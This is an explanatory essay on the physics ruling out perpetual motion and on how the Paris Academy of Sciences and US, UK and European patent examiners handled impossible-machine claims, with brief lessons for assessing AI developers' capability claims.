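# How patent offices and scientific bodies handled impossible-machine claims, and lessons for AI capability claims

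## Perpetual motion and the laws that rule it out

A perpetual motion machine is a hypothetical device that does useful work forever without drawing on any source of energy. It cannot exist because it would break one of the laws of thermodynamics, the part of physics that deals with heat, work and energy. Inventors have nevertheless proposed such machines since the 12th century, and many have claimed that theirs worked. Scientific academies, patent offices and standards laboratories have at various times refused to examine the claims, told the inventor to supply proof, attended demonstrations, or measured the machine themselves.

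Perpetual motion is the standard example of an impossible-machine claim, meaning a claim to have built a device whose stated effect contradicts a well-established law of nature. The procedures patent offices and scientific bodies used for such claims are of new interest because regulators, buyers and other scientists now have to decide which developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to believe about what their systems can do and how safe they are, and what evidence to ask for. Whether those procedures suit AI claims depends on what "impossible" meant in the original cases, which takes some physics to explain.

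### The overbalanced wheel

*The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man* (Jenkins, 2013) traces the classic design to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II, who proposed fixing weights to the rim of a wheel so that they would shift as the wheel turned and keep it from ever balancing. In the Marquess of Worcester's version, conceived around 1640, the weights on the right always hang further from the centre than those on the left. A weight has more turning effect the further it hangs from the axle, so it seems that the right-hand side should keep the wheel turning for ever.

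An overbalanced wheel throws its weights outward on the way down and draws them in on the way up, but this leaves fewer weights on the descending side at any moment. Three equal weights hanging 4 feet out from the axle have a turning effect of 12, and so do four of them hanging 3 feet out on the other side. The two sides balance, so the wheel rocks a little and settles.

A more general argument covers every variant of the design without any counting. Lifting a mass m through a height h takes work mgh, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and lowering it through the same height releases the same amount. Over one full turn of the wheel, each weight returns to its starting height, so gravity's total work on it is zero, whatever path it took and however the arms fold. Friction at the axle takes a little energy every turn, so the wheel eventually stops. John Desaguliers, the Royal Society's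 curator of experiments, argued in 1721 that a device moved only by gravity must keep lowering its centre of mass to gain speed, or even to hold its speed against friction. A wheel cannot keep lowering its centre of mass, because each turn brings it back to the same position.

In *On The Conservation of Force*, a public lecture from the winter of 1862–63, the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz illustrated the point with a weight-driven clock. A one-pound weight that sinks 5 feet keeps the clock going for a day. When the string runs out, the earth still pulls on the weight as hard as before, but the weight can sink no further, and the clock stops until somebody winds it. Pulleys and cranes don't avoid this limit, because they reduce the force needed to lift the weight only by requiring a longer pull.

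### Two kinds of perpetual motion

The Latin term *perpetuum mobile* normally means endless work, not endless movement, as Max Planck (2024) noted in *The principle of the conservation of energy*, a prize essay of 1887 that has only recently appeared in English. A body coasting through space with nothing to slow it would move forever and break no law. A machine with an overlooked source of energy is not a perpetual motion machine either. James Cox exhibited a clock in the 1760s as a true perpetual motion, but changes in atmospheric pressure wound it.

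A perpetual motion machine of the first kind puts out more energy than it takes in, which contradicts the conservation of energy, the first law of thermodynamics. The overbalanced wheel is an example. A machine of the second kind turns heat from its surroundings wholly into work. An example would be a ship that drove itself across the ocean by cooling the water around it. The ship would conserve energy, since its power would come from the sea's heat, but it would violate the second law of thermodynamics, which requires an engine that runs on heat to send part of that heat somewhere colder. Machines of the second kind are harder to recognize as impossible because checking that energy in equals energy out does not expose them.

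### A premise before it was a law

Nobody in 1600 could have given the argument about mgh, because nobody had the concept of energy. People did have a long run of failures, and Planck saw the first trace of the conservation law in that experience. Several of the founders of mechanics were already confident enough that perpetual motion was impossible to reason from it.

Simon Stevin, a Flemish engineer, used the impossibility of perpetual motion in a treatise published at Leiden in the first decade of the 17th century. *On the Principle of the Conservation of Energy*, an 1894 essay by the physicist Ernst Mach, sets out the reasoning. Stevin imagined a triangular block with one slope twice as long as the other, and a closed loop of fourteen equal balls slung over it. Four balls lie on the long slope, two lie on the short one, and the other eight hang underneath in a symmetrical curve. If the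 loop were out of balance, it would start to slide. Each ball would move into its neighbour's place, leaving the arrangement exactly as it was, so the sliding would never end. Stevin declared this false without offering proof, and concluded that the loop must stay still. The eight hanging balls pull equally on both ends, so they can be removed without upsetting the balance, and the four balls on the long slope must therefore balance the two on the short one. From this Stevin derived the general rule that weights on two slopes balance when they are in proportion to the lengths of the slopes.

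Galileo relied on the same idea when he held that the speed a body gains in falling depends only on the vertical drop, whatever the slope. If that were wrong, Planck explains, a body could fall along one curve and climb along another to a point higher than its start. Galileo also supported his claim with an experiment, in which he hung a lead ball on a thread 4 or 5 feet long, let it swing, and saw it rise almost to its starting level. He then drove a nail into the wall so that the thread caught on it halfway through the swing. The ball followed a tighter arc but still rose to the same level.

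Christiaan Huygens generalized this in 1673, stating that weights moving under their own gravity cannot raise their common centre of gravity above its starting height. He added that builders of perpetual motion machines would see their mistake if they understood this principle, and that perpetual motion was impossible "by mechanical means". Mach suspected from this wording that Huygens thought it might be possible by some other means.

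Planck and Mach disagreed about why people came to believe that perpetual motion was impossible. Planck treated the belief as a lesson from failed machines. Mach thought the belief was older than the science of mechanics and had helped to create it, so he concluded that it must have deeper roots than any mechanical observation. Both agreed that competent people had treated perpetual motion as impossible for more than two centuries before anyone could explain in general why.

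### 's Gravesande's falling weight

This premise had no explanation behind it, and in the 1710s Willem 's Gravesande, professor of mathematics and astronomy at Leiden, challenged it with a respectable argument. It grew out of a dispute over which quantity nature conserves when bodies move. René Descartes had held that it was the "quantity of motion", mass times speed (mv). Gottfried Leibniz held that it was mass times the square of the speed (mv²), which he named *vis viva*, or living force.

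Leibniz reasoned that raising one pound by 4 feet takes the same effort as raising four pounds by 1 foot, because both amount to four lifts of one pound by 1 foot. Galileo had shown that a body needs only twice the upward speed to reach four times the height. Descartes's measure therefore gives the single pound 2 units of force at the start and the four pounds 4, even though both do the same amount of lifting, while Leibniz's measure gives both 4. Leibniz also objected that Descartes's measure would make perpetual motion possible, which he regarded as absurd.

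's Gravesande accepted Descartes's measure and drew the same consequence from it, but he believed the consequence was true. A body falling from rest through a height h reaches a speed v = √(2gh). With g at about 32 feet per second per second, a fall of 1 foot gives 8 feet per second and a fall of 4 feet gives 16, which is also the speed a body needs to climb 4 feet. Call the force gained in a 1-foot fall one unit. If force is proportional to speed, climbing 4 feet takes two units. Suppose the body then comes down in four 1-foot drops, landing on a solid step after each and giving up all its force. The four drops yield four units. Two units send the body back to the top, and the other two are left to overcome friction and do useful work, so the cycle can repeat.

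| If force is proportional to | Gain from four 1-foot falls | Cost of a 4-foot climb | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed (mv) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| speed squared (mv²) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The arithmetic is correct. Leibniz and 's Gravesande agreed that perpetual motion is possible if force is proportional to speed, but they could not decide by logic alone whether to accept the conclusion or reject the assumption. 's Gravesande tested the assumption by dropping masses onto beds of wax or soft clay and measuring the depth of the dents. The results convinced him that the force of a falling body grows in proportion to the height of the fall, and therefore to the square of the speed, and he withdrew the argument in 1722. The English physicist Thomas Young later described the same pattern, in which a ball moving twice as fast makes a hole four times as deep.

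Modern physics uses both quantities. A force acting over time changes a body's momentum, which is mv and has a direction, while a force acting over a distance changes its kinetic energy, which is proportional to mv². Denting and lifting both require a force to act over a distance, so energy was the right measure for 's Gravesande's machine.

However, he retracted only his belief in perpetual motion by gravity alone. Jenkins reports that he believed for the rest of his life that the German inventor Orffyreus had found some new force of nature that kept a covered wheel turning. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli encouraged him with a theory of "mixed" perpetual motion, in which gravity worked together with some other active principle, and no one could prove them wrong with the mechanics of the 1720s.

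### The general law

Half a century later, *Perpetual Movement*, an entry in the first edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, still showed caution about the reach of mechanics. It claimed only that "there is reason to think" such a movement is impossible. It argued that a perpetual machine must run in a cycle, and that any gain of force within the cycle meets an equal counter-action, leaving nothing to overcome friction. Planck observes that by the time the Paris Academy of Sciences stopped accepting perpetual motion proposals in 1775, most people already believed that methods beyond mechanics would fail too. They had no proof of this. Helmholtz told his audience that 18th-century mathematics could exclude a machine driven by the known mechanical forces, but that excluding one that also used heat, chemistry, electricity or magnetism required a law covering all of them.

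The French engineer Sadi Carnot took the first step in 1824, using the same kind of argument as Stevin. A heat engine produces work by taking heat from a hot body and passing heat to a cold one. Carnot considered ideal engines that can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If engine B could get more work than engine A from the same amount of heat and the same two temperatures, B could run forwards and use part of its output to drive A backwards. A would return the heat to the hot body, and B's extra work would be left over, produced from nothing. Carnot ruled that out and concluded that all ideal engines working between the same two temperatures must yield the same work from the same amount of heat.

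Carnot wrongly believed at the time that heat was an indestructible fluid, but his result survived. Once physicists understood that an engine uses up heat in doing work, the coupled engines counted as a perpetual motion machine of the second kind, because the surplus work would come entirely from the heat of the cold body. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson rebuilt the argument on that basis around 1850, and it became the second law of thermodynamics.

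The first law of thermodynamics needed a fixed conversion rate between heat and work. Julius Robert Mayer, a German physician, proposed in 1842 that the quantity of "force" in nature is constant across all its forms, and James Joule, an English manufacturer, supplied measurements from 1843 onwards. In one of his refined experiments, he turned paddles in a brass vessel of water and compared the work he put in with the warming of the water. He found that warming a quantity of water by one degree Celsius took as much work as lifting it 424.9 metres. Stirring mercury in an iron vessel gave 425 and 426.3 metres, and rubbing ring-shaped iron surfaces together under mercury gave 426.7 and 425.6. Calculations from the compression and expansion of gases agreed with these figures to within about a metre for air, oxygen and hydrogen, and about six metres for nitrogen.

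Helmholtz set out the general law in his 1847 memoir *On the Conservation of Force*, whose title he later reused for his lecture. He began by assuming that no combination of natural bodies can produce force continually from nothing. If a set of bodies does work in moving from one arrangement to another, then returning them to the first arrangement must take exactly as much work, whatever the route. Otherwise one could go out by the route that yields more work, return by the one that requires less, and repeat the cycle to gain work without limit. From this he derived that, for bodies that attract or repel one another with forces depending only on distance, the energy of motion (½mv²) plus the energy stored in their positions never changes.

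Even the founding paper of energy conservation took the impossibility of perpetual motion as a premise, so citing its derivation as independent proof of that impossibility would be circular. The law's strength comes from the measurements. After Joule, anyone who claimed a perpetual motion machine of the first kind was contradicting closely agreeing measurements from water, mercury and gases, as well as the long record of failed wheels. Scientists were slow to recognize this. According to Mach, the leading German physics journal rejected both Mayer's paper and Helmholtz's memoir.

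### Three types of impossibility

Very few things that people call impossible are ruled out as firmly as perpetual motion. *Patently Impossible* (Seymore, 2011), a study of how American patent law treats incredible inventions, divides them into three types.

Type I covers inventions whose method conflicts with known scientific principles or basic laws of nature. Perpetual motion belongs here, although Seymore's example is alchemy, the attempt to turn a cheap metal such as lead into gold. Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen by nuclear means in 1919, so changing one element into another is possible, but an alchemist could not do it with a furnace. Seymore therefore assigns the type to the particular invention rather than to the problem it is meant to solve.

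Type II is pseudoscience, work that looks scientific but has no scientific foundation. Seymore cites an electrified cage that was supposed to improve the extrasensory perception of the person inside it. His warning signs include widespread scepticism, results that others cannot reproduce, ideas that never develop, no connection with other sciences and no peer-reviewed publications. These are weaker grounds for rejecting a claim than conflict with a scientific law, because some of them describe how people have responded to the claim, and scientists can doubt a true claim. In 1900 the chemist Moses Gomberg reported a molecule in which carbon formed three bonds instead of the textbook four, and his colleagues took decades to accept his explanation.

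Type III covers things that nobody can do yet but somebody may do later. Seymore's example is regrowing lost teeth in adults, which had some early support. In 2007, researchers reported growing a tooth bud in a dish and transplanting it into a mouse, where it reached full size. He worries that patent examiners and courts are too quick to classify such inventions as one of the other two types, so that sound work enters the patent system late or never.

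No known law of nature forbids most of what developers say their AI systems can do, so a surprising claim about AI will usually be more like a claim to have regrown a tooth than a claim to have built an overbalanced wheel. Refusing to examine perpetual motion machines leads to almost no missed discoveries, but refusing to examine surprising AI claims would exclude true claims as well as false ones.

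## The Paris Academy's refusal to examine claims after 1775

The best-known default refusal, a standing rule against examining a whole class of claims, covered perpetual motion but began with a problem in geometry. In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris had to deal with a paper by Dufé de la Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans, who believed he had squared the circle. This means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. A circle of radius 1 has an area of π, so the side of the square must be √π, and many people who tried the problem simply offered what they thought was the exact value of π.

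La Frainaye's value for π was 256/81, or about 3.1605. Archimedes had proved about two thousand years earlier that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7, roughly 3.1408 and 3.1429, so any competent reader could see that La Frainaye's value was wrong. La Frainaye had reached it by defining the square root of a number as one eighth of that number, which is true of only one positive number, 64.

Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reconstructs the decision from the Academy's manuscripts. On 3 May the members discussed whether to keep receiving papers on squaring the circle and similar subjects, which took up much time to no purpose, and voted to receive and examine no more on squaring the circle. The minutes mention only the circle, but the Academy also applied the refusal to perpetual motion and to trisecting the angle (dividing any angle into three equal parts with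 ruler and compass). The mathematician Ernest William Hobson adds doubling the cube, and names the Marquis de Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, as the author of the published account.

### A problem without a proof

Almost all mathematicians in 1775 believed that squaring the circle was impossible, but they could not prove it. A writer in the Academy's memoirs for 1701 had said that geometers would have declared the problem impossible long before if they had dared to do so without absolute proof. Johann Heinrich Lambert took a first step toward a proof in 1768 by showing that π is irrational, which means that no fraction of whole numbers equals it exactly. This rules out 256/81 and every other fraction as the value of π, but it does not prove that the circle cannot be squared, because some irrational lengths can be constructed. For example, √2 is the diagonal of a square with sides of length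 1. Few people noticed Lambert's result at the time.

In the 19th century Pierre Wantzel showed that a ruler and compass can produce only lengths that solve certain polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that π solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, so squaring the circle with these tools is impossible. His proof came 107 years after the Academy had stopped considering the problem.

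### From written reports to silence

Jacob counts more than 300 papers on the circle, by about 150 authors, sent to the Academy from 1686 onwards. At first the Academy treated them like any other submission. It appointed members as commissioners, who examined the paper and wrote a report for the minutes. Submissions increased sharply around 1740, and the Academy began to spend less effort on each one. It might name four or five commissioners for a learned subject, but never more than two for the circle, and from 1745 usually one.

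Some authors received no answer. In 1754, a third of the papers the Academy "forgot" were about the circle. Jacob finds that this had little to do with their content, and that a paper could disappear because no willing member was free to read it. Other authors received insults. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, the mathematician who co-edited the *Encyclopédie*, wrote "this paper is worth nothing" on one manuscript in 1746 and submitted no other report. The Academy had also tried a small-scale version of the later ban in 1745, when it refused to examine any more work by Ancelot, a member of a religious order, after his tenth paper.

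François Nicole, another member, found a way to reject claims with less work. He calculated the areas of regular polygons drawn just inside and just outside a circle, repeatedly doubling the number of sides. The value of π must lie between those given by the inner and outer polygons, so a commissioner could check a proposed value against Nicole's tables and reject it if it fell outside these limits, without following the author's reasoning. Nicole hoped that authors would use the tables to check their own work.

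The tables were precise enough to catch very small errors. An author named Clerget proposed 672,416,761/214,036,900, about 3.14159269, which is wrong only at the eighth decimal place. Nicole showed that a polygon of 24,576 sides drawn around the circle gives a smaller figure, 3.14159267, so Clerget's value had to be too large. Clerget replied in 1752 with 65 pages. He argued, mistakenly, that Nicole had made the outer polygon too small by dropping remainders when extracting square roots. Nicole had carried sixteen figures to be sure of eight. Clerget also objected, correctly, that Nicole was both a party to the dispute and its judge.

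Showing an author that his number was wrong did not show him where his reasoning had failed. Jacob describes one such case in *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières*. In 1727 Jacques Mathulon, a Lyon physician, deposited a large sum with a notary for anyone who could publicly prove him wrong. Nicole proved in the *Journal des sçavans* that Mathulon's result was false, but did not locate the mistake. Nicole had given up the money to the poor, and Mathulon refused to pay until a Lyon court awarded them 1,000 écus.

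Robert Basselin, an emeritus professor of philosophy at the University of Paris, received a much fuller answer. His value for π was 3.1416, which lies within Archimedes's limits, and his argument used so much private terminology that the mathematician Alexis Clairaut had trouble summarizing it. Clairaut's first report caught only a minor error. After many meetings with Basselin, he found the main one. Basselin had assumed that four areas were evenly spaced in size when only three were. A learned journal then published a twenty-page analysis. Basselin sent the Academy another paper in 1742, but the Academy did not comment on it.

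Jean-Étienne Montucla published a history of the problem in 1754 to educate many such authors at once. Jacob suspects that the Academy encouraged it. However, Montucla wrote for people who already knew advanced mathematics, so the authors he wanted to discourage could not follow him. The number of papers fell between 1756 and 1760, but Jacob attributes this mainly to food shortages and the Seven Years' War, and the number rose again afterwards.

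### The dispute inside the Academy

By then the members disagreed about whether to answer these authors at all. Between 1742 and 1745, d'Alembert wrote six negative reports on ten papers by Ancelot, all of which repeated the same error in slightly different forms. In 1750 he took 87 days to write four lines on another author's paper, when commissioners usually reported within ten days. Jacob thinks d'Alembert originated the 1775 decision.

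Other members thought they could teach the authors something. In 1767 Alexandre Pingré wrote four pages on an author named Chimoni, whose formula related a circle's diameter to the length of an arc. Pingré tried the formula on arcs of 36, 60 and 90 degrees and got 3.1417, 3.1425 and 3.1463 for π. Since the true value is just under 3.1416, the results showed Chimoni that he had mistaken an approximation, which improved as the arc shrank, for an exact rule.

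Edme-Sébastien Jeaurat, an astronomer who had taught mathematics at the military school, handled nearly all the papers on the circle for more than ten years, explaining errors and advising authors to learn what the problem was before writing again. Jacob thinks Jeaurat's patience probably explains why the ban came in 1775 and not around 1750, when d'Alembert had already given up. The timing had more to do with staffing than with any discovery about circles. In 1775 Jeaurat took over an astronomical periodical, the *Connaissance des temps*, and had much less time. The other members were also busier, and several authors had become unusually troublesome.

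The work of examining claims may not have been as heavy as the Academy suggested. Jacob's list of reports includes nine for 1768, all by Jeaurat, which together fill little more than six pages. Page counts leave out the time he spent checking calculations and answering letters, but nine short reports a year would not have overwhelmed an academy with several members to share them. The real difficulty was that reports did not end disputes. Jean-Sylvain Bailly warned in 1769 that if claimants could appeal and obtain new commissioners, every member of the Academy would have to serve before the claimants were convinced.

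### The four published reasons

The first of the Academy's four reasons for refusing papers on the circle was mathematical. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had offered proofs that no general method could find the area of any slice of a circle from its chord, the straight line joining the ends of the arc. The Academy inferred that the same was probably true of the whole circle. The proofs made this more plausible but did not establish it, because a problem with no general solution can still have solutions in special cases. For example, a ruler and compass can trisect a right angle, though not every angle.

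The Academy's second reason was that more than 70 years of experience had shown that criticism was useless and the authors could not be dissuaded. Ancelot, Basselin and Clerget fit that description, as does Seguin, a lawyer from Rennes, who admitted after advice from the astronomer Cassini that he had not understood the question, then sent in another solution. But the records contain more papers from authors who persisted than from those who were persuaded, because persistent authors kept writing. The roughly 300 papers came from 150 authors, an average of two each, and Ancelot alone sent ten, so many authors can have written only once or twice. Nobody knows whether they stopped because a report convinced them, because it offended them or because they lost interest. The Academy's experience is a better argument for limiting repeat submissions than for refusing to read anyone's first paper.

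The third reason was a false rumour that governments had promised large rewards for squaring the circle. Jacob confirms that the rumour existed and traces part of it to the will of Jean-Baptiste Rouillé de Meslay, a magistrate who died in 1715. He left the Academy money for two prizes, one for finding longitude at sea and improving navigation. His son contested the will, and in 1717 a literary newspaper covering the case wrongly reported that the will included money for squaring the circle. Within a year, a man who said he had solved both longitude and the circle claimed a reward from the Academy. But only about a tenth of the people who sent in solutions asked for money, and the Academy could have denied the rumour without refusing to read their work.

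Finally, the Academy said that the obsession had ruined families and disturbed public order, and that humanity therefore required it to act. Mathulon did lose his deposit, and only the king's intervention saved the Chevalier de Causans, an infantry colonel, from the courts and ruin. But Jacob found that only about ten of 150 authors defended their work unreasonably, and she found no evidence that any of them had disturbed public order. Montucla's book had helped give the opposite impression. Jacob shows that he described about a tenth of the authors she later identified, choosing people who were notorious or connected with the Academy of Lyon, to which he belonged.

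Jacob concludes that the underlying reason for the refusal was scholars' near-certainty that the problem had no solution, which the Academy took care not to cite. The scholars turned out to be right. The Academy also risked very little, because Thomas Fantet de Lagny had already published π to more than a hundred digits and no navigator or engineer needed an exact construction. Whether a refusal makes sense depends on both how unlikely a discovery is and how much would be lost by missing it. Strong agreement among experts is a weaker guarantee when there is no proof behind it; in the same period, the Academy wrongly doubted that stones fell from the sky.

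### Protests and exceptions

The strongest protests were about the Academy's duties. A few months before the vote, a notary named Dumont had complained that academies existed to advance the sciences and therefore had to acknowledge what people sent them. Simon Linguet, a journalist and disbarred lawyer, compared the ban to a synod deciding to stop answering questions from its own clergy. He did not trust his geometry enough to judge any of the solutions, but he thought members with royal pensions had no right to refuse the work.

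Linguet was defending Le Roberger de Vausenville, an inventor from Rouen who had once been an official correspondent of the Academy. Jeaurat and a colleague, Jacques Cousin, had rejected Vausenville's solution in January 1775 because its basic proposition was false. In 1779 he sued them and d'Alembert for 150,000 livres that he believed Rouillé de Meslay had left for the discovery. He called the ban an act of despotism and accused the Academy of using it to keep the money. The astronomer Jérôme Lalande replied in a newspaper that he had the printed will and that it did not mention the circle. The ban had made Vausenville's accusation somewhat plausible, since an institution that refuses to examine a claim cannot easily show that it has no other motive for rejecting it.

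No scholar is known to have objected to the Paris Academy's decision. The Academy of Lyon adopted the same policy in 1783, after a commissioner described one author's solution as a delirium. The Lyon academy saw silence as a way to spare the author's pride. Jacob found no equivalent decision in the publications of the Royal Society in London or the Berlin Academy, but she believes that scholars across Europe followed the Paris rule in practice.

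The rule did save work. Jacob's list contains only three entries after the vote, and two of them concern a request for a reward and Vausenville's lawsuit. The third is Cousin's 1777 report on a paper called "On the impossibility of squaring the circle". Jacob suggests that the title led the Academy to hope for a genuine proof of impossibility, but Cousin found only eccentric remarks about points being tiny round bodies. The exception was still sensible, because a complete ban on the subject would also have excluded Lindemann's proof. Jacob wonders whether the ban also discouraged serious mathematicians. Charles Hermite, who proved a similar result about the number e, declined to attempt π and wished others success, but he did not mention the ban in that remark, so this is only a possibility.

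### Perpetual motion under the same rule

The four reasons concern squaring the circle, and some apply to machines better than others. Gregory's and Newton's proofs have no bearing on perpetual motion. The mechanics of 1775 could rule out only purely mechanical machines, so for other kinds the Academy again relied on a long record of failed attempts.

Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion*, a notice from December 1852, reported that many Americans believed the French Academy and the Royal Society had standing offers of great prizes for perpetual motion and for squaring the circle. The American consul had written to the Academy on behalf of a fellow citizen to ask about the perpetual motion prize. The members voted unanimously to reply that there was no such prize and that they had a rule against considering any communication on the subject. The Academy's 1775 refusal was still in force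 77 years later, but the misunderstanding it had hoped to end also persisted.

The 1775 rule was also harder to apply to machines than to circle-squaring. A commissioner could tell from one sentence that a paper claimed to square the circle, but inventors used the term "perpetual motion" loosely. In 1724, before he turned to geometry, Mathulon published a book that ended with some fire-driven machines of his own invention. Jacob reports that he called them "perpetual motion". Because they ran on fire, they were not perpetual motion machines in the sense that physics forbids, but under the 1775 rule a secretary who went by Mathulon's description would have rejected them without examining them.

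## How patent examiners reject machines that cannot work

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to an invention for a limited time in return for publishing a description of it. Patent offices receive applications for perpetual motion machines, much as the Paris Academy received papers on squaring the circle, but an examiner cannot leave an application unread. The examiner has to study it, give reasons for any objection and let the applicant reply. This takes far more work than the Academy's 1775 rule, but it protects inventors who, like Mathulon, use the term "perpetual motion" loosely.

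In 2015, Othman Bin Ahmad applied to the UK Intellectual Property Office for a patent on "Perpetual motion heat engines". The phrase "perpetual motion" appeared 61 times in his description and seven times in his claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. The examiner could not tell whether he meant the phrase literally. Micklewright (2019), the hearing officer who decided the case, asked Ahmad, who answered that his machine would not run forever without an input of energy.

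Micklewright then checked whether the application was consistent with that answer. Ahmad had described a power system for vehicles in which a heat pump recovers energy that the engine would otherwise waste. In its "perpetual motion" mode, the system runs on recovered energy with the burners off until friction and leaks eventually stop it, as Ahmad acknowledged in the description. Micklewright concluded that the machine broke no law of physics and did not require Ahmad to remove the phrase. The remaining faults were ordinary drafting errors. For example, Ahmad's main claim called for a "plurality" of each component. Ahmad thought this meant one or more, but it means two or more, so the claim excluded every version of the machine he had described.

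### The presumption of truth

American examiners also begin by working out what the applicant is claiming. They then judge whether the invention would work. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* set out this procedure. American law treats whether an invention works, which lawyers call operability, as part of the requirement that it be useful. An invention that does not do what the applicant says it does therefore lacks utility under section 101 of the patent statute.

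An invention fails the usefulness requirement only if it is totally incapable of achieving a useful result, so a machine that works crudely or only some of the time passes. An applicant who lists several uses needs only one to be credible.

The examiner must also start by presuming the applicant is telling the truth. In the leading case, *In re Langer* (1974), the court that then heard patent appeals held that the Office must accept a statement of utility unless a skilled person would have reason to question its objective truth. The skilled person is an imaginary practitioner with ordinary knowledge of the field. Under the guidelines, examiners may not assume a statement is false because of its field, and must treat "incredible utility" as "a conclusion, not a starting point".

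The guidelines list inventions that the courts have found inoperable, including a perpetual motion machine, a flying machine that flapped, and a magnetic treatment to change the taste of food. Under the same guidelines, examiners should not treat these examples as a general rule. The United States therefore does not refuse any type of machine by default, even perpetual motion machines. An examiner has to make the case against each machine separately, even when the title can make the outcome nearly certain.

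### How the burden shifts

To overcome the presumption, the examiner must present a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to justify a rejection if the applicant offers nothing in reply. *In re Gaubert* (1975) established that the Office must give factual reasons for doubting that an invention works, rather than merely question it. Examiners should cite documents such as textbooks, journal articles or other patents where they can, and otherwise explain the science. Seymore notes that an examiner who relies on common knowledge without citing a document is in a weak position, because the applicant can demand a source. If the examiner cannot make the case, and the application meets the other requirements, the Office must grant the patent.

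*In re Cortright* (1999) describes doubt as reasonable when an undertaking is inherently unbelievable or involves implausible scientific principles. An examiner can easily reject an overbalanced wheel on the second ground, since any physics textbook explains the conservation of energy. Justifying a rejection takes much more work when the examiner has no such law to cite. The guidelines warn that past failures to treat a disease do not, on their own, justify doubting a new treatment.

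The guidelines are inconsistent about how strong the examiner's case must be. In one passage the examiner must show that a skilled person would probably doubt the applicant's statement, and in another that the skilled person would consider it false. The difference hardly matters for perpetual motion, but it could matter for new science. A chemist who read Gomberg's report of three-bonded carbon in 1900 might well have doubted it without considering it false.

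*In re Brana* (1995) concerned a patent application for compounds to treat tumours. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, held that applicants have to provide evidence that their invention works only after the Patent Office has provided evidence that a skilled person would reasonably doubt it. Similar compounds had already worked against tumours in living test subjects, so nothing in the application itself gave a skilled person reason to doubt the claim.

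Once the burden has shifted, the applicant can narrow the claims, argue against the examiner's reasoning or submit new evidence. Seymore reports that sworn statements from experts in the field carry the most weight, provided they show that the invention itself caused the result. Statements from laypeople carry little, because a layperson usually cannot rule out other causes. The examiner must then consider all the evidence afresh, including the original application, and decide whether the invention is more likely than not to work, a standard known as "preponderance of the evidence".

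The standard of proof is the same for every invention. *In re Chilowsky* (1956) explains that an applicant who contradicts established scientific principles may need more evidence, or a different kind of evidence, to reach the same degree of certainty. Edward Walterscheid, quoted by Seymore, argued in 1980 that this equality means little in practice, because once an examiner shows that a claim is highly speculative or incredible, the applicant faces an "exceedingly difficult burden of proof". That burden is appropriate for a perpetual motion machine, but it is harder to defend when the case against an invention consists mainly of expert opinion.

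Cold fusion falls somewhere between these two situations. It is a claimed nuclear reaction in which hydrogen fuses at room temperature. Because hydrogen can come from water, the reaction would provide almost limitless energy. Critics object that fusion needs temperatures of millions of degrees, like those at the centre of the sun. In *In re Swartz* (2000), the Federal Circuit upheld the Patent Office's rejection of a cold fusion invention for lacking both utility and enablement.

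The judges in *Swartz* had to decide only whether the Office had enough evidence for its finding, not whether cold fusion is possible. An applicant whose claims an examiner has rejected twice can appeal to a board within the Office and then to the court. The court defers to the board on questions of fact, including whether an invention works. Seymore points out that some scientists consider cold fusion impossible or pseudoscientific, while others expect it to work within a few decades.

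### Why one failure breaks two rules

Under the enablement requirement in section 112 of the statute, the description must teach a skilled person to make and use the invention. An examiner who finds that a machine cannot work rejects it under both section 101, the utility requirement, and section 112, because nobody can teach someone to use a machine that does not work. Both rejections depend on the same finding, so an applicant who disproves it overcomes both.

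A machine can be useful even if its inventor describes it badly. The Supreme Court recognized this in *Mowry v. Whitney* (1871), where it said that a process might be highly useful even though its inventor had failed to teach others how to carry it out.

Danny Speas's patent application failed the enablement requirement for a reason that had little to do with thermodynamics. He claimed "any and all devices and systems" that violate the second law, which would have covered every perpetual motion machine of the second kind. *In Re Speas* (2008), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, describes the one device he had worked out, in which a magnet lifts a ferrofluid, a liquid that responds to magnets, out of a reservoir. Helped by the random motion of the fluid's particles, capillary action, the effect that draws water into a paper towel, then pulls the fluid sideways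 out of the weakening field and along a tube. Drops form at the end of the tube and turn a wheel as they fall back into the reservoir.

Speas believed that heat from the surroundings supplied the energy. But fluid at a steady temperature must give up as much energy leaving a magnetic field as it gained entering, and the same capillary forces that draw a liquid into a tube keep it from dripping out the other end. The court did not need to address these physical problems. It upheld the rejection because a description of one wheel, even one that worked, does not teach anyone to build every device that gets work from a single source of heat.

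Seymore wants examiners to drop the separate operability test and rely on enablement alone. He thinks the operability test depends too much on what an examiner finds believable, whereas enablement depends on technical facts about the description. His proposal would catch a claim as broad as Speas's, but it would be less effective against a claim to one particular overbalanced wheel, supported by perfect drawings. A skilled person could build that wheel as drawn, so the description's only fault is that the wheel would not keep turning. Under *Brana*, an examiner assessing enablement must also presume that the description is true unless there is reason to doubt it, which brings back the question of what is believable. Seymore has also argued that applicants in complex technologies should have to supply working examples, and that would replace some of this judgement with evidence.

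### Industrial application and sufficiency in Europe

European patent law requires industrial application rather than utility as such, meaning that some kind of industry must be able to make or use the invention. The application must also describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to carry it out. The World Intellectual Property Organization's *PCT International Search and Preliminary Examination Guidelines*, which cover international applications, treat an invention that clearly cannot work as failing both the American and the European test.

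| | The invention must work | The description must teach it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | utility (section 101) | enablement (section 112) |
| United Kingdom | industrial application (sections 1 and 4) | sufficiency (section 14) |
| European Patent Office | industrial application (Article 57) | sufficiency (Article 83) |

At the European Patent Office (EPO), the objection depends on how the applicant words the claims. According to *Chapter III* of the EPO's guidelines, on industrial application, an examiner can object under Article 57 only if the claim states what the machine is for. If the applicant claims only an arrangement of parts, the objection is insufficient description, because a factory could manufacture a wheel with sliding weights even though it would not run by itself. *Insufficient disclosure*, also in the guidelines, adds that examiners raise both objections when the applicant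 claims the function.

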